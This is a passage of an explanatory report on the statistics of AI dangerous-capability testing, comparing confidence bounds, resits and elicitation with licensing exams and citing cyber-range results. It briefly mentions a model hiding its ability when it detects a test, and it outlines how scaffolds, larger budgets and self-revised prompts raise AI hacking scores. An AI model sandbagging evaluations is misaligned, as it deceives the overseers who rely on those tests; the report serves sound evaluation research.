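The first step of Rudner's method doesn't require a population of models, so a developer can report the chance of a wrong decision at a few specified levels of true capability, much as Lee calculates accuracy separately at each level of ability. With the trigger at 61.3, a model with a true capability of 65 is missed 17% of the time and a model at 70 about 1% of the time, while a model at 60, which is not dangerous, sets off a false alarm 37% of the time. Regulators can interpret these figures without agreeing on which models to average over, provided the developer has a sound estimate of the SEM for the model it is testing.

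## What can a few trials show about an AI's success rate?

Tests for dangerous capabilities often consist of one long task that a model attempts a few times. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), for example, gives each model between 5 and 15 runs at attacking a simulated company network. The observed score is the number of successes, such as 3 out of 10, and the true score is the success rate the model would have over an unlimited number of runs.

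The coin-toss formula for the conditional SEM doesn't work for counts like these. It gives an error of zero whenever a model fails every run, even though a model that fails ten times might succeed on another run. A bell curve is little better because it is symmetric, while a model whose true rate is close to 0% can score far above that rate but only slightly below it. Testers need a method that calculates the probabilities of small counts directly.

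### Exact bounds

Clopper and Pearson published such a method in 1934. To find the upper bound, the tester raises the assumed success rate until the chance of getting the observed number of successes or fewer falls to 2.5%. The lower bound is the rate at which the chance of getting the observed number or more is 2.5%. For 3 successes in 10 runs, the bounds are 7% and 65%. Intervals built this way contain the true rate in at least 95% of tests, whatever that rate is.

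The calculation is easiest when the model never succeeds. A model with a success rate of p fails n independent runs in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. There is no lower bound to find, so the tester can put the whole 5% on the upper side, set the expression equal to 0.05 and solve for p:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model fails all ten runs of a task, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is 26%. A model with that success rate would still fail all ten runs in about 5% of tests, so ten failures don't rule it out. *Target-Oriented Statistical Compression* (2026) presents the same calculation as a hypothesis test, in which the tester assumes that the success rate is at least some value and rejects that assumption if n failures in a row would then be too unlikely.

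As with exam scores, the 26% doesn't mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of being lower. A tester who considered every rate from 0 to 100% equally likely before the test could say afterwards that the rate has a 95% chance of being below 24%.

When n is large, the upper bound after n failures and no successes is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Hanley and Lippman-Hand described this shortcut, known as the rule of three, in a medical journal in 1983.

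| Runs, all failures | Exact 95% upper bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 29 | 9.8% | 10.3% |
| 59 | 5.0% | 5.1% |
| 299 | just under 1% | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | just under 0.1% | 0.1% |

Readers comparing published 95% bounds need to know whether the 5% chance of error is all on one side or split between two. *Learned but Not Expressed* (2026) looked for "non-causal" solutions, a kind of fantastical content, in 100 outputs from each of three AI models and found none. It gives an upper bound of 3.6% on the rate for each model and 1.2% for all three together, with 2.5% on each side. Putting the whole 5% on the upper side would lower these bounds to 3.0% and 1.0%. Similarly, if an AI fails all ten trials, the upper bound on its success rate is 26% with the whole 5% on the upper side and 31% with 2.5% on each side.

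The cautious choice is the upper end of the interval in an AI capability test and the lower end on a licensing exam. A developer who sees no successes in ten runs and records a success rate of 0% ignores that upper end.

### The UK network range

AISI's range, or simulated network, The Last Ones has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to taking over the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to do so, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

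In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later checkpoint (saved version) of the same model finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. Results from a harder range, Zero Energy, followed in December. Zero Energy has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, and Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the number of runs.

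| Model | Range | Runs finished | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 72% to 100% |
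| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |

A twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra stopped early because of an infrastructure fault. If AISI had counted it as a failure, the lower bound would be 62%.

The newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones six times and the earlier one three times, but their intervals overlap between 26% and 65%. If the checkpoints were equally able and luck alone divided the nine finishes between them, the newer one would get six or more about 18% of the time. The difference is therefore weak evidence of improvement by itself. Results on Cooling Tower also point to improvement, since the April version never finished that range. Smaller differences are hardly any evidence. For example, The Decoder reported GPT-5.5's score on The Last Ones as 2 of 10, for which the interval is 3% to 56%, and AISI's figure in May was 3 of 10.

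The width of these intervals affects where to put a trigger. Suppose a developer defined the dangerous level as finishing The Last Ones half the time. With the trigger at 5 finishes in 10 attempts, a model exactly at that level would fail to set it off 38% of the time. Lowering the trigger to 3 cuts that chance to 5%, and Mythos Preview's April result would have set it off. But a model with a true success rate of 20% would also set off the lower trigger 32% of the time, compared with 3% for the higher one.

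A developer might instead define the dangerous level as being able to finish the range at all. One finish would then show that the model has reached that level, and the interval would only describe how often it finishes. No number of failures could prove that the model is below the level, since a model that never finished in testing might still have a success rate of one in a thousand. A developer who wants to claim that a capability is absent therefore has to name the success rate below which it counts as absent.

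### Showing that a capability is absent

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, ICML) argues that current practice readily shows what a model can do but rarely provides rigorous evidence of what it can't do. It treats the claim of absence as a one-sided test. The tester sets a safety threshold, p₀, and starts by assuming that the model's success rate is at least that high, which puts the burden of proof on the claim that the model is safe. After k successes in n independent runs, the tester may reject the assumption only if a model with a success rate of p₀ would seldom get k or fewer successes.

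They also derive curves for the test's power, which is the chance that it clears a model whose success rate really is below p₀. A test with low power usually fails to clear a harmless model. The table gives an example with p₀ at 10%, a 5% limit on missed dangers, and a harmless model that succeeds on 2% of runs.

| Independent runs | Trigger (successes) | Chance of missing a model at 10% | Chance of a false alarm for a model at 2% |
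|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 29 | 1 | 4.7% | 44% |
| 46 | 2 | 4.8% | 23% |
| 61 | 3 | 4.9% | 12% |

With ten runs, the trigger has to be zero successes, so every model sets it off. A model at the dangerous rate of 10% fails all ten runs 35% of the time, so even ten failures are too little evidence to clear a model. With 61 runs, the trigger is three successes, or about 5% of the runs, which is half the dangerous rate. More runs would bring the trigger closer to that rate.

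The 5% limit is a convention, and a developer should choose the limit based on the losses from each kind of error. Under the minimax rule, a 5% risk of missing a model exactly at the dangerous level is right if missing a dangerous model is 19 times as bad as flagging a safe one.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tools to published results and found that several widely cited evaluations reporting negative findings were underpowered at the success rates implied by the accompanying policy claims. The tests had too few trials to support those claims, though the models may still have lacked the capabilities. The finding also depends on the success rates that Bukkapatnam and Karuturi inferred. A developer who never stated a rate could dispute the inferred one, but that would show that the original claim had no definite meaning.

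A developer who tests for several capabilities has more chances to declare one absent by mistake. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi give corrections for this, as well as a sequential version of the test that can stop early. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the permitted error by the number of capabilities. With five of them, the permitted risk of missing a danger falls from 5% to 1% per test, and the number of clean runs needed to conclude that a success rate is below 10% rises from 29 to 44.

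Claims about what models can't do have failed closer statistical scrutiny. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) re-examined a well-known finding that language models do worse on mathematics problems when researchers change the details. After allowing for differences between individual problems, it found a statistically significant decline in only 8 of 20 models. For several of them, part or all of the decline came from larger numbers in the changed problems.

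### Rare failures and clean results

Kaur (2026), in the single-author preprint *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean result proves when what testers are looking for is rare. The paper concerns how often a model produces harmful output on request, rather than whether it has a dangerous ability, and its harm rates are assumptions. The arithmetic also applies to capability tests, but Kaur's sample sizes need some adjustment.

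Kaur calls the chance that a harmful model produces no harmful outputs on a test the false certification probability, which is again (1 − p)ⁿ. On AdvBench, a widely used public set of 520 harmful requests, this probability is 0.5% for a model with a harm rate of 1%, 59% at a rate of 0.1%, and 95% at 0.01%. The eight public test suites that Kaur reviews contain between 250 and 2,100 prompts. Keeping the probability below 5% takes 299 prompts at a harm rate of 1%, which seven of the suites have, and 2,995 at 0.1%, which none has.

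A clean result should change a tester's mind only to the extent that a harmful model is less likely than an acceptable one to produce it. The likelihood ratio measures this by dividing the harmful model's probability of a clean result by the acceptable model's. A model with a harm rate of 0.1% gets through AdvBench clean 59% of the time, and a model with half that rate does so 77% of the time, so the ratio is 0.59/0.77, or 0.77. For a tester who thought the two models equally likely beforehand, a clean result would lower the chance of having the worse one from 50% to only 44%. With harm rates of 1% and 0.5%, it would lower that chance to 7%.

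Kaur compares each harm rate with half that rate because safety reports most often claim a 50% reduction. This takes larger samples than a comparison with zero. At a harm rate of 1%, it takes 458 clean runs, meaning prompts that don't produce the harm, to cut the odds that the model has the higher rate by a factor of ten. If the alternative were a model that never produced the harm, 230 would be enough. Comparing two models takes even more prompts. Kaur calculates that an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 1% to 0.5% requires about 3,679 per model. Capability testers often want to distinguish a dangerous model from one that can't do the task at all, so they need roughly half as many clean runs as Kaur's figures for a single model suggest. They still need ten times as many if the rate that worries them is ten times lower.

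Kaur also compares a clean result with a single failure, meaning one harmful output in the whole test. The single failure is the stronger evidence when the worse model's harm rate is below roughly 0.7/n, where n is the number of prompts. At that rate, the worse model would be expected to produce 0.7 harmful outputs in the whole test. With 520 prompts, the threshold is 0.13%, or about one in 750. Far below this threshold, either model is likely to produce a clean result, so that result does little to distinguish them. A single failure then has a likelihood ratio close to 2, because the worse model is twice as likely to produce one.

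Above the crossing rate, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure. Kaur's leading example is a harm rate of 1%, where the clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence. But at that rate a single failure also favors the safer model, because a model with a 1% harm rate would produce about five harmful outputs in 520 prompts and one with half that rate about two or three. Kaur notes that this happens at any rate above twice the crossing rate. So the harm rate must be between 0.13% and 0.27% for a single failure to count against the model and still be weaker evidence than a clean result.

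Kaur concludes that testing with fixed prompts can't provide strong enough evidence about very rare harms at any realistic cost. Even if none of 100,000 prompts produces harm, the odds that the tested model is the worse one fall by less than half if the worse model's harm rate is below about 1 in 72,000. Kaur gives a formula for how strong the evidence must be, based on the prior odds and the loss ratio.

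Better tests can provide more evidence with fewer trials. Suppose a team of expert testers would find a dangerous ability in 90% of the models that have it and wrongly report it in 10% of those that don't. One campaign that finds nothing then cuts the odds that a model has the ability by a factor of nine. These figures are Kaur's illustrations. A developer would have to measure the detection rate on a reference model known to have the ability, and few laboratories publish such a rate. If the model being tested hides its ability when it detects a test, the rate measured on the reference model will overstate the team's chance of finding it.

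### Repeated runs of one task

All the calculations so far assume independent runs, but runs of the same task usually have similar results. If a task requires a trick, a model's runs will nearly all succeed or nearly all fail, depending on whether it can do the trick. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) divides the variation in an AI agent's results into differences between tasks and inconsistency on the same task. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the variation that comes from differences between tasks. If ρ is 0, repeated runs of a task are no more alike than runs of different tasks, and if ρ is 1, every run of a task has the same result.

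The average of m independent runs has a variance of σ²/m, where σ² is the variance of one run. If each pair of runs of the same task has a correlation of ρ, the variance is (1 + (m − 1)ρ) times as large. The statistician Leslie Kish named this factor the design effect, and it shrinks a sample of n runs to

effective sample = n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The width of a confidence interval grows with the square root of the design effect. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) calculates that a design effect of 1.5 makes the interval 22.5% wider. The effective sample size depends heavily on how the tester divides a fixed number of runs among tasks, as the table shows for 200 runs.

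| Correlation between runs of a task (ρ) | 20 tasks, 10 runs each | 100 tasks, 2 runs each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 200 |
| 0.1 | 105 | 182 |
| 0.5 | 36 | 133 |
| 0.9 | 22 | 105 |

No matter how many times the model repeats a task, that task contributes at most 1/ρ effective runs, where ρ is the correlation between runs of the same task. When ρ is 0.5, the limit is two.

The ten runs of The Last Ones are independent attempts at one network, which *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes as a single task. The interval of 7% to 65% is right for the rate at which Mythos Preview would finish that network, but it can't support a claim about small company networks in general, because AISI had tested only one. Counting the 32 steps separately doesn't help either, because they form a chain, and a run that gets stuck early loses all the later steps. Mythos Preview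 completed 220 of 320 steps over its ten runs, and an interval of about 63% to 74% would wrongly treat those steps as independent.

Clustering makes missed dangers more common. Suppose a model has a 10% success rate across a family of tasks, and a developer runs ten of those tasks three times each. If the 30 runs were independent, the model would fail all of them 4% of the time. With a correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same task and beta-distributed success rates, as in the model for short exams, it would fail all of them 15% of the time. The formula for the effective sample gives 15 runs, and the chance of 15 independent failures is 21%, so the formula overstates the effect of clustering in this case. Kaur calls it a rough guide for this purpose and recommends the beta-binomial model.

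Kaur's reporting template asks testers to estimate ρ from the test or give an upper bound on it, but when every run fails, the results have no variation from which to estimate it. The developer then has to take ρ from a stronger model's results on the same tasks or assume the worst and count each task once. If a model fails all three runs on each of ten tasks, counting each task once gives an upper bound of 26% on its success rate, while counting all 30 runs gives 10%.

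Testers can also mix up the units they are counting. Kaur's example is the 2023 report on Anthropic's Claude 2, in which the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. The exact interval for that rate is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, so the share of harmful responses among the 1,640 that users might have received is a different figure, which readers can't calculate from the report. Expert testers face the same problem, because a hundred messages to a model are one trial if each is based on the last reply.

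Researchers who published AI tests in 2025 and 2026 dealt with clustering in several ways:

- *SpatialBench* (2025), a test of biological data analysis, gave each model 146 problems three times. It averages the three results for each problem and treats the 146 averages as the sample.
- *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025), which measures whether AI agents break EU law, has 600 requests that its makers derived from 60 originals. It reports ordinary intervals alongside intervals that group the requests by original.
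- *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) separates whether a run succeeds at all from how well it scores if it does, and warns that looking only at successful runs can bias the estimate of variation.
- *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* (2026) reports two standard errors, one for how much the score would change if the researchers ran the same tasks again, and another that groups results by task.

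The last distinction matters most for a capability threshold. A small rerun error shows that a developer would get much the same score by repeating the test, but the threshold concerns what the model could do on tasks outside the test. Error bars that account for those other tasks are wider. AISI calculates its error bars for cyber time horizons by resampling both the tasks and the runs within them. Its suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. If AISI had run each task five times, treating the runs as 30 independent successes would put the success rate on such tasks above 90%, but counting only the six tasks would put it above 61%.

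Error bars don't account for a fault that all the runs share. A router error in Zero Energy let the models reach internal systems that AISI had meant to protect, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), so all 23 completed runs by the two Astra models started from an easier position than AISI intended. The network also had no security team responding to the attack. More runs would have narrowed the interval, but the measured success rate would probably still have been too high for the network AISI designed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168, so 299 runs would cost about $50,000, a small sum for a company that trains such models. Those runs would estimate its success rate on Zero Energy to within about six percentage points, but they would still test it on only one hardened network.

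## What do repeated attempts do to the error rates?

The error rates of a single sitting understate how many unqualified people a board eventually licenses, because a candidate who fails can usually try again. A candidate who passes by luck keeps the licence, and nobody asks for a second sitting to confirm it. If a candidate has probability p of passing one sitting and learns nothing between sittings, the chance of passing at least one of k sittings is

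1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A candidate whose true score is one SEM below the cut has a 16% chance of passing on a single attempt, a 40% chance of passing at least once in three attempts, and a 58% chance of passing at least once in five.

| Candidate's true score | 1 sitting | 3 sittings | 5 sittings | 10 sittings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two SEMs below the cut | 2% | 7% | 11% | 21% |
| One SEM below | 16% | 40% | 58% | 82% |
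| Half an SEM below | 31% | 67% | 84% | 98% |
| At the cut | 50% | 88% | 97% | over 99% |

On the example exam, with the cut at the standard of 65, a single sitting produces 48 false passes and 63 false fails per 1,000 candidates. If everyone who fails retakes it up to twice without improving, there are 104 false passes and 6 false fails. Total errors stay at about 111, so accuracy stays at 88.9%, but most of the harm shifts from candidates to the public. With a loss ratio of 5, the total loss rises from 303 to about 528.

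Late passes are also weaker evidence of competence than early ones, because most competent candidates have already passed and left. In the example exam, about 7% of the people who pass at the first sitting fall short of the standard, compared with 42% at the second and 67% at the third. Margolis and colleagues cite a 2006 chapter by Clauser and colleagues that shows the same increase in false passes in sittings with only repeat candidates.

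*Likelihood of examination success relating to exam re-sits, timing and frequency*, McLachlan's review for the NHS training body Health Education England, summarises that chapter and two earlier studies. Millman (1989) calculated that a candidate whose true score was 5% below the cut had a 15% chance of passing on the first attempt and an 80% chance of passing within ten, and that a borderline candidate had a better than 90% chance after three resits. Both results agree with the formula.

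Clauser and Nungester (2001) simulated an exam with a reliability of 0.92, taken by a group in which 90% were proficient. The false-pass rate was 20% at the first sitting and doubled after two resits. These rates must be shares of the unqualified candidates, who made up only 10% of the group. After two resits, the exam had passed as many of them as a single sitting of an exam with a reliability of 0.69, which would need only about a fifth as many questions.

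The 2006 chapter compared one sitting with three and found that when a board lowers the pass mark or allows more resits to reduce false fails, false passes increase disproportionately.

### Limits, averages and higher cuts

A board can respond by limiting attempts, averaging scores or raising the pass mark. Clauser and Nungester considered raising it by a quarter of a standard deviation at each resit, which is 2.5 points on the example exam. The table compares these remedies for candidates who do not learn between sittings.

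| Rule | Passes eventually: one SEM below the standard | At the standard | One SEM above |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sitting only | 16% | 50% | 84% |
| Three sittings, any pass counts | 40% | 88% | over 99% |
| Two sittings, any pass counts | 29% | 75% | 97% |
| Three sittings, average of all scores so far must reach the cut | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Three sittings, cut rises 2.5 points each time | 21% | 67% | 96% |
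| Three sittings, cut of 71.1 for everybody | 2% | 17% | 64% |

Counting the latest score instead of the best makes no difference if candidates stop once they pass, because the passing score is then both the latest and the best. The last row applies the minimax rule at L = 5 to all three sittings together instead of to one, which raises the cut from 68.7 to 71.1.

Averaging and a rising cut do best in the table because they keep most of the protection of a single sitting and still pass nearly all the competent candidates who had bad luck. Both are hard to defend to the people they fail. Under a rising cut, as McLachlan points out, a resitter can fail with a score that passes a first-time candidate on the same day. Margolis and colleagues warn that this may raise concerns under equal protection, the US constitutional rule that the law must treat people in similar positions alike. Averaging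 can fail candidates because of their performance on an earlier exam. A single higher cut avoids these complaints, but a candidate one SEM above the standard would pass the first sitting only 29% of the time.

Many American boards limit the number of attempts. The USMLE, the US medical licensing exam, reduced its limit from six attempts at each step to four for applications from 1 July 2021. The stated reasons were the integrity of the exam and consistency with the limits of most state boards. The California Acupuncture Board's *Other Boards’ Policy Regarding Exam Retakes* (2014) quotes a California law that already required doctors to pass Step 3 within four attempts. For a candidate one SEM below the cut who never improves, reducing the limit from six attempts to four lowers the chance of passing from 65% to 50%.

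McManus and Ludka (2012), in *Resitting a high-stakes postgraduate medical examination on multiple occasions*, argue that no fixed limit on attempts is rational, because luck helps a little more with each attempt from the second on, with no jump at the fourth or the seventh. They studied the MRCP(UK), a three-part exam for hospital doctors that has allowed unlimited attempts since 1999. Of the 10,951 people in their data who passed all three parts, only 2.8% needed more than six attempts at any part. A limit of six would have stopped those few, but not the larger number who got lucky on a second or third try. They also cite a Georgia case in which the court called it "arbitrary and capricious" to presume teachers unfit for life after six failures.

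They would prefer a pass mark that rises with each attempt and perhaps also depends on how badly the candidate failed before. This applies the Bayes rule to a candidate's own history and uses the evidence better than a limit on attempts does. McLachlan still favours a limit, because candidates are more likely to see it as just. He proposes four attempts, then at least a year of targeted training, then two more attempts.

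### Do retakers pass because they have learned something?

The formula assumes that candidates learn nothing between attempts, but most who resit have studied. A candidate who was below the standard in spring but above it in autumn should pass in autumn, so the false-pass figures above are upper limits.

Scores can rise at a resit without any learning. People who fail have, on average, had slightly bad luck, so their next scores tend to be higher even if they haven't studied. McLachlan reports a 2015 study by Feinberg and colleagues that put this effect at about 0.14 standard deviations. Gains at a resit are typically 0.3 or 0.4 standard deviations, so luck would explain between a third and a half of them. Seeing the same questions again seems to matter little on knowledge exams. After 541 radiographers failed an exam, researchers randomly gave each of them either the same paper or a parallel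 one. Those with the same paper worked faster but did not score higher.

The best evidence of learning comes from McManus and Ludka, who analysed 70,856 attempts at Part 1 of the MRCP(UK) by 39,335 candidates. In their model, each candidate has a starting level, a ceiling and a rate of improvement towards that ceiling. Average performance improved until the tenth attempt, by smaller amounts each time. Regression to the mean cannot explain all of this improvement, because it would have lowered the marks of candidates who failed with above-average marks, and they improved too.

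The typical candidate scored about 4, 7 and 9 points higher on the second, third and fourth attempts than on the first. The random error in one attempt, the standard error of measurement (SEM), was about 4.5 points. A candidate who started one SEM below the pass mark and improved at this pace would be almost at the mark by the second attempt and half an SEM above it, and therefore competent, by the third. Their chance of passing within three attempts would be 88%.

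Other candidates never reach the pass mark in ability. The ceilings averaged about 10 points above it, with a standard deviation of 11, so roughly one candidate in five has a ceiling below it. For these candidates, more attempts only add chances to pass by luck. Late passers include slow learners as well as lucky candidates, which weakens McLachlan's claim that people who pass after four attempts without retraining are probably false passes. However, he also cites a study of the exam that overseas doctors take to work in Britain, which found that doctors who needed more resits were more likely to be censured later by the regulator. The number of failures evidently helps predict problems in practice, even if it can't identify which late passers are unsafe.

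Learning also affects which score a board should trust. In a study of Belgian medical applicants that McLachlan describes, those who passed a knowledge test on a resit later performed more in line with their resit score than with their first score. A study of an American licensing exam found the same. Averaging scores therefore handicaps the people who improve most. Someone who scores 55, studies hard and then scores 70 twice averages 65.

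When a candidate near the cut passes a retake, it is hard to tell whether they improved or were lucky. On NBRC's adult critical care exam, a candidate with a true score two points below the cut has about a 34% chance of passing at each sitting without further study, and a 72% chance of passing at least once in three. NBRC sensibly advises candidates who fail by only a point or two to study, telling them they are unlikely to pass a retake otherwise, but these chances are far from low. In a study by Hays and colleagues (2008), which McLachlan also reviews, 83% of candidates who missed the pass mark by one SEM passed the resit. On the example exam, about 32% of such candidates would pass with no learning. The two exams differ, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that most of Hays's candidates had improved.

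### Several tries at one task

On an AI capability test, unlike on a licensing exam, repeated tries make a missed danger less likely and a false alarm more likely, because they can only raise the score and a high score is the alarming result. The usual method is best-of-k scoring, which counts a task as solved if any of k tries succeeds. A model with a 10% success rate on a task has a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten tries and a 96% chance in thirty.

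Whether 10% or 65% is the right figure depends on what a misuser could do. Best-of-k is appropriate when a misuser loses little by failing and can easily recognise success. For example, someone looking for a way into a common program can test each attempt on a private copy and keep the one that works. If a failed attempt alerts the target's security team or uses up scarce materials, the success rate of a single try is closer to the real risk. A misuser also gains little from ten answers if they can't tell which one is correct.

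Testers can serve both purposes by publishing the number of successes and the number of tries. AISI did this when it reported that Claude Mythos Preview finished its simulated company network in 3 of 10 runs. If the true rate is 30%, an attacker with three tries would have a 66% chance of succeeding at least once. The confidence interval for the rate is 7% to 65%, which gives a range of 19% to 96% for the chance of at least one success in three tries.

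An average score over many tasks isn't enough to calculate the success rate with repeated tries. A model that succeeds on 10% of tries at every task and a model that always solves one task in ten and never solves the rest both average 10% on single tries. With ten tries per task, the first solves about 65% of the tasks and the second still solves 10%. Testers therefore have to repeat each task or report results task by task. The trigger must also be based on the same number of tries as the score. A developer who sets a trigger for ten tries but scores single tries makes the test much less sensitive without changing the trigger.

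### Repeating the whole assessment

Repeating a whole AI assessment until it clears the model is like letting a candidate retake an exam until they pass. With the dangerous level at 65, an SEM of 3.9 and a trigger at 61.3, one assessment misses a model exactly at the dangerous level 17% of the time. If the developer reruns the assessment after each alarm and accepts the first clearance, the chance of missing the danger is 42% within three assessments and 60% within five. To keep that chance at 17% over three assessments, the developer would have to lower the trigger to about 58.9.

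Successive versions of a model raise the same problem. Suppose a version sets off the alarm, and the developer adjusts it and tests again. If the adjustment reduced the dangerous ability, clearing the new version is as legitimate as passing a candidate who has studied since failing. If it didn't, the retest only gives the model another chance to be cleared by measurement error. A clearance right after an alarm should therefore count for less than one for a model that has never set off the alarm, unless the developer can show separately that the ability is gone.

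Averaging the three assessments is better, because it reduces the SEM to about 2.2 if their errors are independent. The developer can then set the trigger at 62.8, which keeps the miss rate at 17% for a model at the dangerous level and lowers the false alarm rate for a model at 60 from 37% to 10%.

Testers can safely stop early if they fix the stopping rule beforehand and it allows for repeated looks at the results. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use the sequential probability ratio test. After every run, the tester compares how probable the results so far would be for a dangerous model and for a harmless one, and stops only when the ratio crosses a limit. If the dangerous model succeeds on 10% of runs and the harmless one on 2%, each failure multiplies the ratio by 0.9/0.98, or 0.92, and each success multiplies it by 0.1/0.02, or 5. With limits that allow about a 5% chance of missing the dangerous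 model, 34 failures in a row clear the model, and each success adds about 19 to the number of failures required. The harmless model needs about 48 runs on average, compared with 61 for a fixed test with similar error rates. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi put the average reduction in runs at up to 40% when the capability is absent.

Improvised early stopping has no such protection. A developer might require 29 runs without a success and start a new set of 29 whenever a run succeeds. A model with a 10% success rate has a 4.7% chance of passing any one set, but a 21% chance of being cleared within five sets.

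### Testing many capabilities at once

A developer may test a model for ten dangerous capabilities, with a separate trigger for each. Suppose the model is harmless in all ten areas, with a true score of 55 in each against a dangerous level of 65. If each trigger is set at 61.3, the model has a 5% chance of setting off any given trigger and, if the errors are independent, a 41% chance of setting off at least one.

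The standard remedy is to raise the score that triggers an alarm on each test. Bonferroni's correction would raise it from 61.3 to 65.0, which would cut the false alarm rate per test from 5% to 0.5% and bring the overall rate back to about 5%. But the tests would then miss a model exactly at the dangerous level in one area 50% of the time instead of 17%.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi start their tests by assuming that a model is dangerous, so they use the same correction to limit the risk of wrongly clearing it. They also offer Simes's correction, which ranks the results and applies the strictest limit only to the strongest. So if a report mentions a "correction for multiple testing" without stating the starting assumption, readers may not know which error the correction reduced.

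Decision theory gives a reason not to adjust the triggers for the number of tests. If each capability has its own safeguards and its own losses from errors, the expected losses add up, so the best trigger for each capability is the one that would be best if the developer tested nothing else. Ten tests produce more false alarms than one, but each alarm is still justified at the chosen loss ratio. If a single alarm puts the model under all the safeguards, a second false alarm adds no further loss, which is an argument for lower triggers.

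## How much does an AI's score depend on the testers' effort?

The triggers so far allow for luck in a model's score, but not for testers who fail to bring out what the model can do. A model may fail a hacking task with a plain prompt but succeed with a debugger, a larger budget or some extra training. Testers call the work of bringing out such abilities elicitation. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines the aim of elicitation as finding the score a model would reach with about as much enhancement as a motivated bad actor would give it. The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance testers bring out and the performance a more determined user could bring out.

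Random error raises some scores and lowers others, but weak elicitation nearly always lowers them, because a poor prompt can hide an ability but not create one. A few faults raise scores. For example, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* that a model may solve a task from memory if it saw the task during training. In tests for dangerous abilities, a low score clears the model, so weak elicitation mostly leads testers to miss dangers, which is usually a worse error than a false alarm.

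Repeating a test doesn't reveal how much the testers' limited effort lowered the score, because the reduction is part of the true score (the expected score over repeated runs under the same conditions). If the testers set too short a time limit, the model runs out of time on every run, and more runs only give a more precise estimate of its score under that limit, not of what it could score with enough time.

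### Gains from better tools, prompts and training

The best-known case involves an older model, GPT-4 Turbo. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) report in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that the model at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a type of memory flaw, in a public test called CyberSecEval 2. Project Naptime then gave it a new scaffold, the software that supplies a model with tools and organises its steps. With this scaffold, the model exploited 71% of the flaws in a single attempt and all of them with several attempts.

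Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, measured how much an attacker could improve an AI agent on a small budget. They used an open model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, and 36 tasks from a hacking competition for high-school students. With its basic scaffold and one try per task, the model solved 58% of them. Using eight hours of processor time, which cost less than $36, the researchers raised its score to over 81% without outside knowledge or a stronger model.

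The most effective method was to have the model rewrite its own instructions after each failed try, which worked better than simply trying again. Wei and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on 33 of its own successful runs, and it then did better on tasks it had not trained on. Part of the gain comes from the extra tries, since the baseline allowed only one. Extra tries help less when an attacker can't undo a failure.

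Outsiders can also reveal how much a developer's own testers have missed. Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, opened AI tracks at two hacking contests, one with 400 teams and one with 8,000, and paid $7,500 in bounties. The AI teams finished in the top 5% and the top 10%. Petrov and Volkov say some earlier evaluations "dramatically underestimated" AI hacking abilities. A contest ranking can't be converted into percentage points, but a developer could pay outsiders to beat its testers' score on the same tasks with the same model, and treat the improvement as a minimum estimate of what its testers missed.

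Testers can sometimes raise a model's score just by letting it work for longer. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares budgets of 2.5 million and 50 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. On its cyber tasks, the larger budget raised the leading models' time horizon, here the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, from about 2 hours to 14. No model finished the simulated network The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, runs of up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60.

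Newer models gained more from the larger budget than older ones, so a gap that a developer measured on last year's model is probably too small for this year's.

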